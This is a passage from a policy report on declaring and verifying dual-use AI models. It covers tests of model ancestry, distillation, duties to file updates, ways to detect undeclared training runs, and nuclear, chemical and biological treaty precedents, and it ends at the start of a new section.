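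| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order that Nvidia's documentation suggests. But a verifier could not use these shares to identify an individual model's parent. With Cisco's kit, Nemotron models built on Qwen had between one and five Qwen models among their 15 nearest neighbours, and so did those built on Nvidia's own weights. With VAIL's method, at least one Qwen-based model had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours, though other Nemotron models with the same ancestry may have filled some of those places.

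Chang and colleagues measured how well the results agreed with documented ancestry, but they do not report how often either method misses a parent or names a false one. They recommend treating similarity as a reason to investigate, and using official documents, saved checkpoints or an authoritative outside analysis as proof. An authority would need such proof, or a direct test of the two sets of weights, to penalise a developer for a false entry.

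Researchers often depend on modifiers' honesty even when they evaluate these tools. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for finding a model's likely ancestors. It tested the method on models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and took the parent that each uploader had named on Hugging Face as the correct answer. Uploaders who name a parent probably have little reason to disguise it, so good results on their models may not carry over to models whose parent someone is trying to hide.

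| Method | Access needed | Evidence | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file | Identifies exact copies | Any change to the file |
| Order of units (Zhu and colleagues) | Both sets of weights, same design | Found all 69 related pairs out of 210 | Shuffling the units |
| Paired matching (Zhu and colleagues) | Both sets of weights | Separated the same 69 pairs from 141 unrelated ones | Distillation; no successful disguise in the experiments |
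| Cisco's kit | Weights | Group averages follow documented ancestry | Overlap between groups; error rates not reported |
| VAIL's method | The model's scores for possible next tokens | Group averages follow documented ancestry | Similar training data can look like shared weights |

Simpler comparisons of output are less reliable. Zhu and colleagues compared models' next-token probabilities and found that Code Llama differed more from its parent, Llama 2, than some unrelated models did. The tests described earlier for checking which model is answering are good at detecting that a service has switched models, but a verifier looking for a parent already knows that the models differ and wants to know whether they share an origin.

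### Models trained on another model's outputs

Weight tests cannot detect distillation because the new model can start from its own random weights. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher by definition. A developer could distill much of a declared model's ability into a new model, name no parent model and pass every test of the weights.

Researchers disagree about when one model counts as a descendant of another. Chang and colleagues follow a Cisco standard that counts formal distillation, but not training on synthetic data alone, as a link between two models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* counts a distilled model as a descendant when the uploader lists it as one. An authority can avoid the dispute by asking separately where a model's starting weights came from and which models generated any of its training data.

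Comparing models' behaviour gives weak evidence of distillation. In VAIL's results, Nemotron models built on Nvidia's own weights resembled Qwen more than expected, with a Qwen share of 20.4 per cent against 14.9 per cent for the catalogue. Cisco's comparison of the weights found no such excess. Nvidia has documented using Qwen models to produce synthetic training data, which could explain the difference. Chang and colleagues caution that the two catalogues and methods also differ, and that they cannot tell these explanations apart.

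Two models can also resemble each other for innocent reasons. Web pages now contain much text written by popular models, so a model trained on web data may pick up another model's traits without its developer intending it. The two developers may also have bought training examples from the same supplier.

The best evidence may come from payment and computing records. A developer that distils a closed model has to send it a very large number of requests, and the company that runs the model can look for accounts that do this. If the developer runs an open-weight teacher on its own chips, the teacher's developer has no record, but the work still takes compute. In the earlier example of synthetic data, generating the text took more compute than training the new model, so a developer that rented chips for it would have to explain a large charge on its invoices. Generating a smaller, better-chosen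 set of examples might go unnoticed.

### Who should file the update

The original developer is the easiest party for an authority to find, and it should update its filing for the versions it makes itself. It can do little about versions made by others, which can far outnumber its own. The AI Wire reported that Qwen's own team had published only 54 of the 28,531 Qwen models converted to GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers.

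A developer could write a reporting duty into its licence, but people who modify a model often do not keep the parent's licence. Laufer and colleagues found different licences in about 15 per cent of 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models, and the changes tended to be from restrictive to permissive terms. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the original terms. When Gemma derivatives changed licence, they most often adopted Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such restrictions.

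The modifier is best placed to declare a fine-tune because it knows what data it used and why. But many modifiers are individuals who write little about their models. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card was on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30 per cent of derivatives' cards contained a phrase indicating that software had written them. A workable form would have to be very short. It could cover the parent's register number, the source and amount of new data, and whether the modifier had tried to remove safeguards. Fine-tuning software could fill in some of this, as it already does with model cards.

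Hosting platforms see far more uploads than any regulator does. A platform could require uploaders to name a derivative's parent model before it publishes the derivative. It could also calculate the upload's hash, compare its weights with those of declared models, and notify the authority when an upload matches a declared dual-use model. These duties would be new for platforms because, under the European Commission's guidelines, a hosted model's provider is the developer that uploaded it, not the site's operator.

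Comparing every upload with every declared model would be expensive, so a platform could reasonably start with models that name a declared parent or pass a certain number of downloads. Platforms should not have to decide whether a model is dangerous, because they have neither the evaluators nor the legal authority to do so. A platform that faced fines for wrong decisions would probably remove harmless research. A duty on platforms would push some people towards foreign sites or private file-sharing, but it would still cover the places where most users look for models.

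The company or person that runs a model (the deployer) knows which tools it has connected and which filters it has turned off. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own customers may never upload the result, so no platform would see it. The authority could require deployers to file if they offer a service to the public, as China already does. Criminals who run a model on their own computers would ignore the rule.

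The most practical arrangement is for whoever modifies a model to be responsible for the content of the updated declaration, and for the platform to check that one exists. The original developer would report its own new versions, and deployers would file updates for altered models that they offer to the public without publishing the weights. Most updates would take minutes if each party only had to supply what it already knows.

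### Weights that nobody can recall

An authority that finds a serious error in the declaration of a closed model can order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. For an open-weight model, it can correct the register and ask platforms to remove the file, but copies will remain on other people's machines. Platforms can use the file's hash to block exact copies, but anyone who changes one weight can upload the model again. This is a strong reason to require developers to declare dual-use open-weight models early enough before release for the authority to test the models that most concern it.

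Open weights also make verification easier. The verifier can test the model or compare it with a suspected parent without the developer's consent, and outside researchers can repeat the work. By contrast, the developer of a closed model can change the weights the day after an inspection. Exempting open-weight models from declaration altogether, as the voluntary US review reportedly does, makes little sense because their declarations are among the easiest to check.

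The risk remains despite these advantages, because inspection without the developer's consent usually starts after publication, when an attacker may already have the weights. Inspectors also cannot recover the full training history from the weights. A small developer might accept a short delay before release in return for fewer demands afterwards, since the authority would no longer need the developer's help to examine the model.

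The authority can also keep testing an open-weight model for years. Better tools and prompting methods may reveal abilities that the first tests missed, even if nobody has altered the weights. The authority should store its own copy of each declared file when it registers the hash, because the developer may later delete the original from its download page and the authority would then have to find a genuine copy elsewhere.

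## Finding models that nobody declared

When a developer doesn't declare a model, the authority has no filing to audit and must look for other evidence, such as chip purchases, electricity bills or reports from employees. Smaller projects leave less of this evidence, and many models below the legal thresholds come from very small projects.

### How small a hidden project can be

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic (FP8). At 50 per cent utilisation, 16 of them would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use this calculation to support a draft treaty that would require owners to register any larger cluster. They call the assumptions realistic but optimistic. The table extends the calculation to other cluster sizes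 and assumes the whole installation draws about one kilowatt per chip.

| H100 chips | Power | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 kW | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | 320 years |
| 16 | 16 kW | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | 20 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
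| 10,000 | 10 MW | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |

Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and draw roughly as much power as two home car chargers. They could train the smallest version of ESM3 in about five days, and the 8-billion-parameter model from the invoice example in ten weeks. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of attack code would take less than an hour. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation, each job would take about two and a half times as long, which is still practical.

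The same chips would need about six years to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, which took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A hidden group with two servers could therefore train most kinds of biological design tool or a small language model, or fine-tune a large open-weight model, but it could not train a large general-purpose model from scratch.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers a cluster of about eight H100s effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. He also cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on less hardware than such a cluster contains. An authority that relied on finding hardware would therefore miss many of the projects it cared about.

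### From a catalogue of methods to their limits

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is an early catalogue of ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres. A state can use five without the other side's permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three involve inspections of data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The last two rely on chips that report their location or how their owners use them.

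The catalogue gives precedents from other fields and ways to evade detection, but not the size of the smallest project each method could find. Scher and colleagues later rated methods by cluster size. The table shows some of their ratings for a government searching its own territory.

| Method | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | Somewhat |
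| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Somewhat | No | No |
| Power monitoring | Somewhat | No | No | No |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
| Black-market monitoring | No | Somewhat | Very useful | Very useful |
| Sting operations | No | No | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |

These ratings are judgements, not measured detection rates, and the team rated no method useful for finding a single chip. But the ratings suggest that a search for small projects should focus on people and transactions.

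### Chip sales and registers

AI chips are easier to track when they leave the factory than after they have reached thousands of owners. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, according to the United Nations brief. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that a single company makes the most advanced lithography machines. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips and their supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres.

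Under a register, each owner would report buying, selling or scrapping a chip. Future chips could also help confirm their location. A server at a known location would send the chip a random challenge, and the chip would sign it with a secret key and return it. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from less than 300 kilometres away. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, points out that chips now in use lack this feature and that owners could add it only to those with suitable firmware.

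Many small clusters could be hidden in the existing stock of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a company. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without identifying the companies, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. One-thousandth of those 4.5 million chips could make up about 280 clusters of 16 chips each. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and these chips would not appear in an ordinary register.

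Even a complete register would show only who owns chips, not which models they train. A university with 500 registered chips could use 16 of them to train an undeclared biology model without buying any more. The register would at least give the authority a list of owners to ask. It would probably exclude gaming cards, although a patient developer could fine-tune a model on them.

### Checks on cloud customers

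Many small developers rent their chips. Reaching 10^23 FLOP on 16 H100s would take about 28,000 chip-hours at FP8, which would cost $84,000 at $3 per chip-hour. The cloud company knows who paid, which chips the customer used and when, though it may not know what the customer ran.

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The department had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the reports. The identity checks were based on a separate order from January 2021. Even if finalised in full, the rule would not have covered American customers, and the reports would have covered only large models.

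Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found customer checks in only two. For smaller models, these checks may be more useful than satellites, because the provider already has the records and an authority can request them after a tip.

A cloud company could send a notice about the duty to declare to any customer that used more than, say, 25,000 H100 chip-hours within six months. The notice would inform developers who did not know about the rule and make it hard for any recipient to claim ignorance later. Many recipients would be running a model for customers or training something harmless, so the company should not treat heavy use as evidence of wrongdoing. A developer could avoid the notice by dividing the work among several providers, and many biological models would not trigger it because they would need far fewer hours.

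### Satellites and electricity

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, holds the equivalent of 199,000 H100s and has 237 MW of power for its computing equipment. The estimate draws on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and regulatory filings, among other sources. Epoch AI's researchers also read building permits and other local documents, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Satellite images can also help check known sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found discrepancies between company announcements and activity on the ground at sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, Tennessee.

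According to Koopmanschap and Barten, these methods start to fail below about 10,000 H100s, mainly because smaller data centres have ordinary-looking cooling equipment. A 10 MW facility can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but the large cooling towers or chillers it needs look out of place there. A 1 MW facility has chillers that resemble those on hospitals and hotels. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container, cooled by equipment much like the air conditioning on 43 per cent of US commercial buildings.

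Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. They caution that their limit of 10,000 chips comes from this one public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Larger sites could also be hidden deliberately. Wasil and colleagues mention putting them underground, pumping their heat into a lake or placing them inside a power station.

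Electricity records have a similar weakness. Data centres use power steadily day and night, but so do cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines. A load of 100 kW is typical of a mid-size commercial customer, and there are millions of those. Sensors inside a declared data centre can distinguish training from other work, but they can't help locate an undeclared one.

### Money, papers and job adverts

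Banks already report suspicious transactions, and Wasil and colleagues suggest asking them to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware. This could reveal a project that spends tens of millions of dollars through newly formed shell companies. But a $500,000 order for two servers would look like an ordinary business expense, and a rental bill of a few thousand dollars a week would attract even less attention. Financial records are more useful once an authority knows which person's or company's purchases it wants to check.

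Developers who are not trying to hide often describe their work in public. Scher suggests copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, which systematically collects scientific literature when checking states' nuclear declarations. An authority could search papers for models that meet its declaration criteria, then check whether they are in its register. This method works regardless of cluster size, so it suits university biology laboratories particularly well.

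Job adverts give weaker evidence. A company with no declared model that advertises for specialists in pre-training and viral genomics might warrant an informal inquiry. Scher recalls estimating with colleagues that tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development, which would make it possible to follow their movements. Far more people can fine-tune an open-weight model, and watching all of them would be impractical and intrusive.

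### Automated searches of model platforms

The most direct way to find undeclared models that have been published is to search the sites where people download them. Hugging Face grew by about 530,000 public repositories between January and August 2026, or roughly 2,500 a day. That is too many model cards for people to read, but software could discard most of the uploads before officials review the rest.

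The software would first remove exact copies by comparing hashes. It would then read each file's parameter count and design, and compare the weights with those of declared models to find derivatives. Among the remaining models, it would look for signs of dual use, such as data on viruses, protein-design functions or high scores on hacking tests. Staff would examine the shortlist and ask the uploaders about any model that seemed to need a declaration.

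The software cannot calculate training compute from the parameter count alone, because compute also depends on the number of training tokens, which it cannot read from the weights. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens is below 10^23 FLOP, while the same design trained on 3 trillion is above it. In such cases, the search can only identify a model to ask the developer about. Rules based on capabilities or training data have the same problem when the model card omits the relevant information.

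Platform searches can find a model trained on a single chip, which satellites and banks could not detect. They should also be fairly cheap, because most of the steps need only the file and its description. People can avoid them by using a private server, a foreign site or a misleading name. An authority would need separate searches for the foreign sites it considered important.

### People who know about the project

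Employees can reveal a project of any size if they know about it and are willing to talk. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. In one case described by Wasil and colleagues, three informants exposed misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. The bank paid a $415 million settlement, and the informants received $83 million.

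Rewards on that scale depend on very large fines. If an authority fined a small developer €200,000 for failing to declare a model, an informant would receive between €20,000 and €60,000, which might not make up for a lost career. The authority could instead offer a guaranteed minimum reward, along with anonymity and protection from dismissal. In the United States, the proposed Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report illegal chip exports. Rahman reported in May 2026 that it had passed the Senate, and he suggests a similar programme for unauthorised training runs.

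Small teams are difficult to detect through whistleblowers. A large company's hidden project might involve engineers, lawyers, accountants and data suppliers, whereas three friends with two servers may have no dissatisfied colleague to report them. AI systems also let fewer people do more of the work. Scher notes that these systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers.

Interviews can reveal information that staff would not volunteer. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to question staff at the facilities they visit, and Wasil and colleagues suggest regular meetings with employees, partly because an employer might block other contact with the authorities. An inspector could ask each person separately which models the team trained that year, then compare the answers. Scher also lists lie detectors, but scientists have not established that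 these tests are reliable for screening employees.

Police and intelligence agencies can obtain search warrants, infiltrate networks that sell smuggled chips, or pose as buyers of illegal AI services. These methods are among the few that could expose a criminal group with one or two servers. They are also expensive and invade privacy, so a country could hardly justify using them on a researcher who forgot to declare a model.

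### Training spread over many small sites

The table of training times applies to a developer with only one 16-chip cluster, but a developer could link several small sites over the internet. Kryś, Sharma and Egan warned that this could make training harder to detect and to shut down. Rahman, a member of MIRI's governance team, has since estimated how well linking sites would evade a register that covered only clusters above 16 H100s.

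He assumes a well-funded developer with ordinary internet connections, up to two years to train the model and an authority actively looking for the project. His simulator combines results from published experiments to estimate how much efficiency the developer would lose by separating the chips. He concludes that such a network could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold. The hardware would cost less than $2 million for 10^24 FLOP, tens of millions for 10^25 and several billion for 10^26. At 10^25, training this way would cost about three times as much as using one data centre.

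The estimates for the largest runs are uncertain. The biggest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and much of the evidence behind the simulator comes from models with no more than 16 billion parameters. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough good training data and can keep the operation secret until training is finished. But he does not count on better methods, which several large laboratories are trying to develop.

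Developers of the smallest models would not need such a network. A network matters most between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, where a single cluster of 16 H100s would take 2 to 20 years. An authority cannot assume that every model in that range comes from a data centre large enough to notice.

Rahman found that monitoring internet traffic would probably fail, and that limiting people's bandwidth would be unacceptable. He recommends registering chips, paying whistleblowers and inspecting suspicious sites at short notice. He also wants registers to cover clusters with a lot of memory, as well as fast ones. This would force a developer to use about five times as many sites to train a model of equal quality. MIRI said in its earlier summary, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), that the change would nearly double the cost, but Rahman's full paper gives an increase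 of about 50 per cent for a 10^25 FLOP model.

The summary also states more confidently that such a network could not stay secret, because it assumes tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians. Rahman's paper estimates that, without the memory rule, a few dozen sites would be enough for 10^25 FLOP. A small, trusted team could plausibly maintain that many. Whistleblowers are therefore a stronger safeguard against a hidden frontier model than against one just below the EU's upper threshold.

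### Why most alarms are false

No single source gives reliable evidence of a small hidden project, but an authority can combine several. However, undeclared dual-use models may be very rare in the places it searches, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that use more than 100 kW. Suppose an authority could examine 20,000 of them, of which ten had trained an undeclared dual-use model. It has three signals, with these invented rates:

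| Signal | Chance of flagging a site with a hidden model | Chance of flagging an innocent site |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, unexplained power use | 80% | 5% |
| Chip purchases that match no declared project | 60% | 5% |
| Suspicious hiring, or a tip from an informant | 50% | 2% |

The power signal alone would flag eight of the ten sites with hidden models and about 1,000 innocent ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. If the three signals were independent, the authority could combine them in different ways:

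| Sites investigated | Hidden models found, out of 10 | Innocent sites flagged | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the power signal | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Flagged by at least two signals | 7 | 88 | 7% |
| Flagged by all three signals | 2.4 | 1 | 71% |

Requiring all three signals makes an alarm much more convincing but misses more than three-quarters of the hidden models. Requiring two finds most of them but also flags 88 innocent owners. That seems reasonable if the first step is a letter asking what the site does, but two signals would be a poor basis for seizing servers or publicly accusing a company.

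The signals may not be independent. An honest AI start-up uses power steadily, buys chips and advertises for engineers, so it could trigger all three. Suppose half of the innocent sites flagged by the first two signals also triggered the third. About 25 innocent sites would then remain alongside 2.4 hidden models, and only 9 per cent of the alarms would be genuine, the same percentage as without the third signal. The authority gains most from a different kind of evidence, such as an employee's account of what the company trained.

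An authority could get fewer false alarms from the same signals if it looked only at owners that had applied for restricted pathogen data, because a much larger share of that group might have trained a dual-use model. But it would miss every developer who obtained the data somewhere else.

### Public models and private ones

Undeclared models are comparatively easy to find if their developers have published them. The authority can search platforms and papers, then test the weights itself. Many of these developers will not have known about the rule, and a reminder may be enough to get them to file. Finding a model late is still a problem, because other people may already have copied it.

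Private models are the hardest to find, and they include the ones people have the strongest reason to hide. A company might train a model on restricted pathogen data for its own research, or a criminal group might fine-tune one for fraud and never share the file. A platform search would find neither model. The company would be easier to trace because it has premises, bank accounts and employees, while the criminal group may have only a rented server under a false name.

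Using a private model can also leave evidence. If a company's public service does much better on tests than its declared model, the authority can ask which model the service is running. Scher includes unexplained gains in capability among the signs inspectors could look for at known AI developers. Police investigating an attack may find model files on a seized computer, and a customer may report a service that sells attack code. Such discoveries usually come after somebody has used the model, and sometimes after it has caused harm.

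A training run may last ten weeks, but the developer has to keep an undeclared model secret for as long as anyone uses it. If the chance of discovery were 10 per cent a year, the chance over five years would be about 41 per cent. A group that used the model once and deleted it would face a much lower risk of discovery.

### Watching the inputs or relying on deterrence

One response to these limits is to put less effort into searching for models and more into controlling what people need to make or misuse them. Chip tracking is one example, but it can do little about small models because chips are already too numerous and widespread. Controlling access to sensitive pathogen data is a better option for biology, though it doesn't cover data that is already public.

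DNA synthesis offers another control point. A person who designs a dangerous virus on a computer usually still needs physical DNA, and the companies that make it can check the order and the customer. These checks apply whether the design came from a declared model, a hidden one or a textbook. Screening can fail if the software detects only known dangerous sequences, or if the buyer splits the order among several suppliers or owns a synthesis machine. Software attacks have no similar control point because they don't require physical materials.

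The other response is to accept that the register will be incomplete and try to make hiding a model not worth the risk. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a party that wants to stay hidden will not cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. A company that would save €200,000 by not filing, and would be fined €15 million if caught, should file if it thinks the chance of discovery is above about 1.3 per cent. If secrecy were worth €5 million, the chance would have to exceed 33 per cent.

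Deterrence can also reduce violations before anyone is caught. Scher informally guesses that a credible ban on frontier AI research would cut such research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. Declaring a model is much less demanding than stopping research, so most companies would have little reason to break the rule. But the remaining offenders would include those with the most to hide, and a fine would do little to deter a group already planning a serious crime.

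Deterrence is better suited to companies and universities, which have money and reputations to lose and can comply cheaply. Controls on data and DNA also hinder biological misuse by people who would never file a declaration. An authority with a small budget should start with platform searches, scientific papers, cloud records and a protected channel for informants, and leave satellites to agencies looking for much larger projects. It would still have to rely mainly on ordinary police work and defences against the attack itself to deal with a criminal who fine-tunes an open-weight model at home.

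## Declarations between states

A national authority that doubts a declaration can demand records, fine the developer or ask a court for a search warrant. A government that doubts another government's declaration has no such powers unless the other government has granted them by treaty. The other government may also be concealing a model itself, either one it trained for its armed forces or one that a company trained and did not declare.

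Even an honest government has reasons to refuse inspection. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin School report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a trade-off between transparency and security, because evidence of compliance can also expose weaknesses. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared they would reveal how his security apparatus worked, which foreign powers could use against him.

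States have faced this problem with nuclear material, chemicals and biology, and have solved it to very different degrees.

### Nuclear material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If a plant received 100 kg, shipped out 60 kg and now holds 32 kg, inspectors know that 8 kg is missing.

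For two decades these checks mainly tested whether declarations were correct. In Iraq, inspectors regularly examined the declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre and reported nothing amiss. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving the Model Additional Protocol, which addresses whether a state's declarations are complete. A state that accepts it also declares its uranium mines, its nuclear research, its production of certain equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask for access with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and take swabs that may reveal traces of undeclared material. According to Scher and colleagues, such arrangements covered 144 states in June 2025.

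An AI agreement could copy the broader declaration by asking each state to list its chips, sensitive datasets and laboratories as well as its models. It could not copy the accounting, which reveals stolen plutonium as a shortage, because someone can copy a model and leave the original intact. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. Deleted software also leaves no residue for inspectors to swab. Chips are the nearest equivalent to nuclear material because inspectors can count them, but the same chips can train both dangerous models and harmless ones such as spam filters.

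### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers ordinary industry because many ingredients of chemical weapons have civilian uses. Its Annex on Chemicals lists chemicals in three schedules, roughly from those with the fewest peaceful uses to those with the most. The convention also covers other plants that make large amounts of organic chemicals, because a state might convert them to weapons production. Companies report to their own government, which sends the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The last column of the table shows the OPCW's industry inspections in 2019, before the pandemic disrupted them.

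| Group | Example | Yearly output that requires a declaration | Yearly output that allows routine inspection | Inspections in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | More than 100 g in a research or medical laboratory | Any declared facility | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | More than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times those amounts | 42 |
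| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | More than 30 tonnes | More than 200 tonnes | 19 |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | More than 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | More than 200 tonnes | 169 |

The 241 inspections covered about 5 per cent of the nearly 5,000 sites that the OPCW could inspect. At that rate, visiting every site once would take about 20 years. For the last two groups combined, the convention requires a state to accept no more than three inspections a year plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20.

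Much of the system for declaring chemicals would suit a register of smaller AI models. The amount of a chemical that triggers a declaration depends on how dangerous it is. Similarly, an authority might list a tiny biological tool but exempt a larger general model. Companies file their chemical declarations through national governments, which know the companies in their own countries, and international inspectors check a sample.

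The comparison fails on quantity because one copy of a model can become thousands. A plant that makes 20 tonnes of phosgene a year is exempt partly because its output limits the harm it could do. The five days' notice that inspectors must give before visiting plants in the last two groups would also be a bigger problem with models. A chemical company would struggle to remove every trace of a banned product in that time, but a developer could replace one set of weights with another in minutes.

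The convention provides a way to check whether declarations are complete. Any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, but no state is known to have done so. After Syria joined in 2013 and declared a chemical arsenal, the OPCW spent more than a decade trying to resolve gaps in that declaration.

### Biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Since the late 1980s its members have exchanged annual reports called confidence-building measures, which cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. The commitment to file these reports is political and carries no legal penalty. In recent years roughly 100 of the nearly 190 members have filed them. Nobody routinely checks the reports, and some governments do not publish theirs.

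The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995 that included declarations and visits to laboratories. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiators argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory, and that visits would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. That December, it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the convention's review conference adjourned without agreement. Harack and colleagues write that the great powers had tolerated a treaty without verification partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them.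 In 2022, members set up a working group that took up verification again.

Biology is the closest of the three precedents to software. A small team can do the work in an ordinary building, the same research can serve defence or attack, and a tiny sample of a pathogen can be multiplied, much as a file can be copied. But a pathogen has to be physically transported and kept alive by trained people, whereas a published model can reach every country within minutes. Software is easier to check in one respect, because a foreign government can download an open-weight model but cannot examine a vial in another country's laboratory.

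### A draft treaty on AI

The most detailed draft AI agreement comes from Scher and colleagues, whose chip-cluster thresholds and ratings of detection methods appeared in the discussion of undeclared models. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the agreement through a technical body, and either country could veto the body's decisions.

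Under the draft, states would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, along with further training above 10^23 FLOP on models that existed before the agreement. A state would have to report any other run above 10^22 FLOP in advance and get approval for it, whether the state or a company planned the run. Smaller runs would need neither a report nor approval.

Scher and colleagues describe a demanding approval process. The report would include all the training code and data, and an estimate of total compute. American and Chinese inspectors would then visit the site and check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Training could begin only after both had agreed in writing. The technical body could ask for saved checkpoints and the finished model, and could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

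States would also move every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities within 120 days. They would submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction.

The table applies these rules to examples from earlier sections.

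| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on attack code | 4.2 × 10^19 | Free |
| Smallest version of the protein model ESM3 | About 6.5 × 10^21 | Free |
| 8-billion-parameter language model | 9.6 × 10^22 | Prior report and approval |
| Largest version of ESM3 | About 1.07 × 10^24 | Banned unless the technical body makes an exception |
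| DeepSeek-V3 | About 3 × 10^24 | Banned |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, which falls just below the EU's lower threshold, the draft goes far beyond any current national rule. The declaration would also be unusually reliable, because inspectors would see the code and data before the developer could alter the record.

The draft would work poorly for tracking biological tools. It requires no declaration of the first two models, although either might interest an authority concerned with dual use. Scher and colleagues were thinking about superintelligence, and they chose a threshold of 10^22 FLOP because models trained at that scale had so far seemed harmless and hobbyists were unlikely to exceed it by accident. The draft also encourages specialised research such as drug discovery and allows exceptions for medical technology, so it might well permit the largest ESM3 too.

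Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, so models in the free zone would become more capable over time. They therefore want to ban research that makes training much more efficient. They would also let the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately for 30 days in an emergency.

### Why most proposals leave small models out

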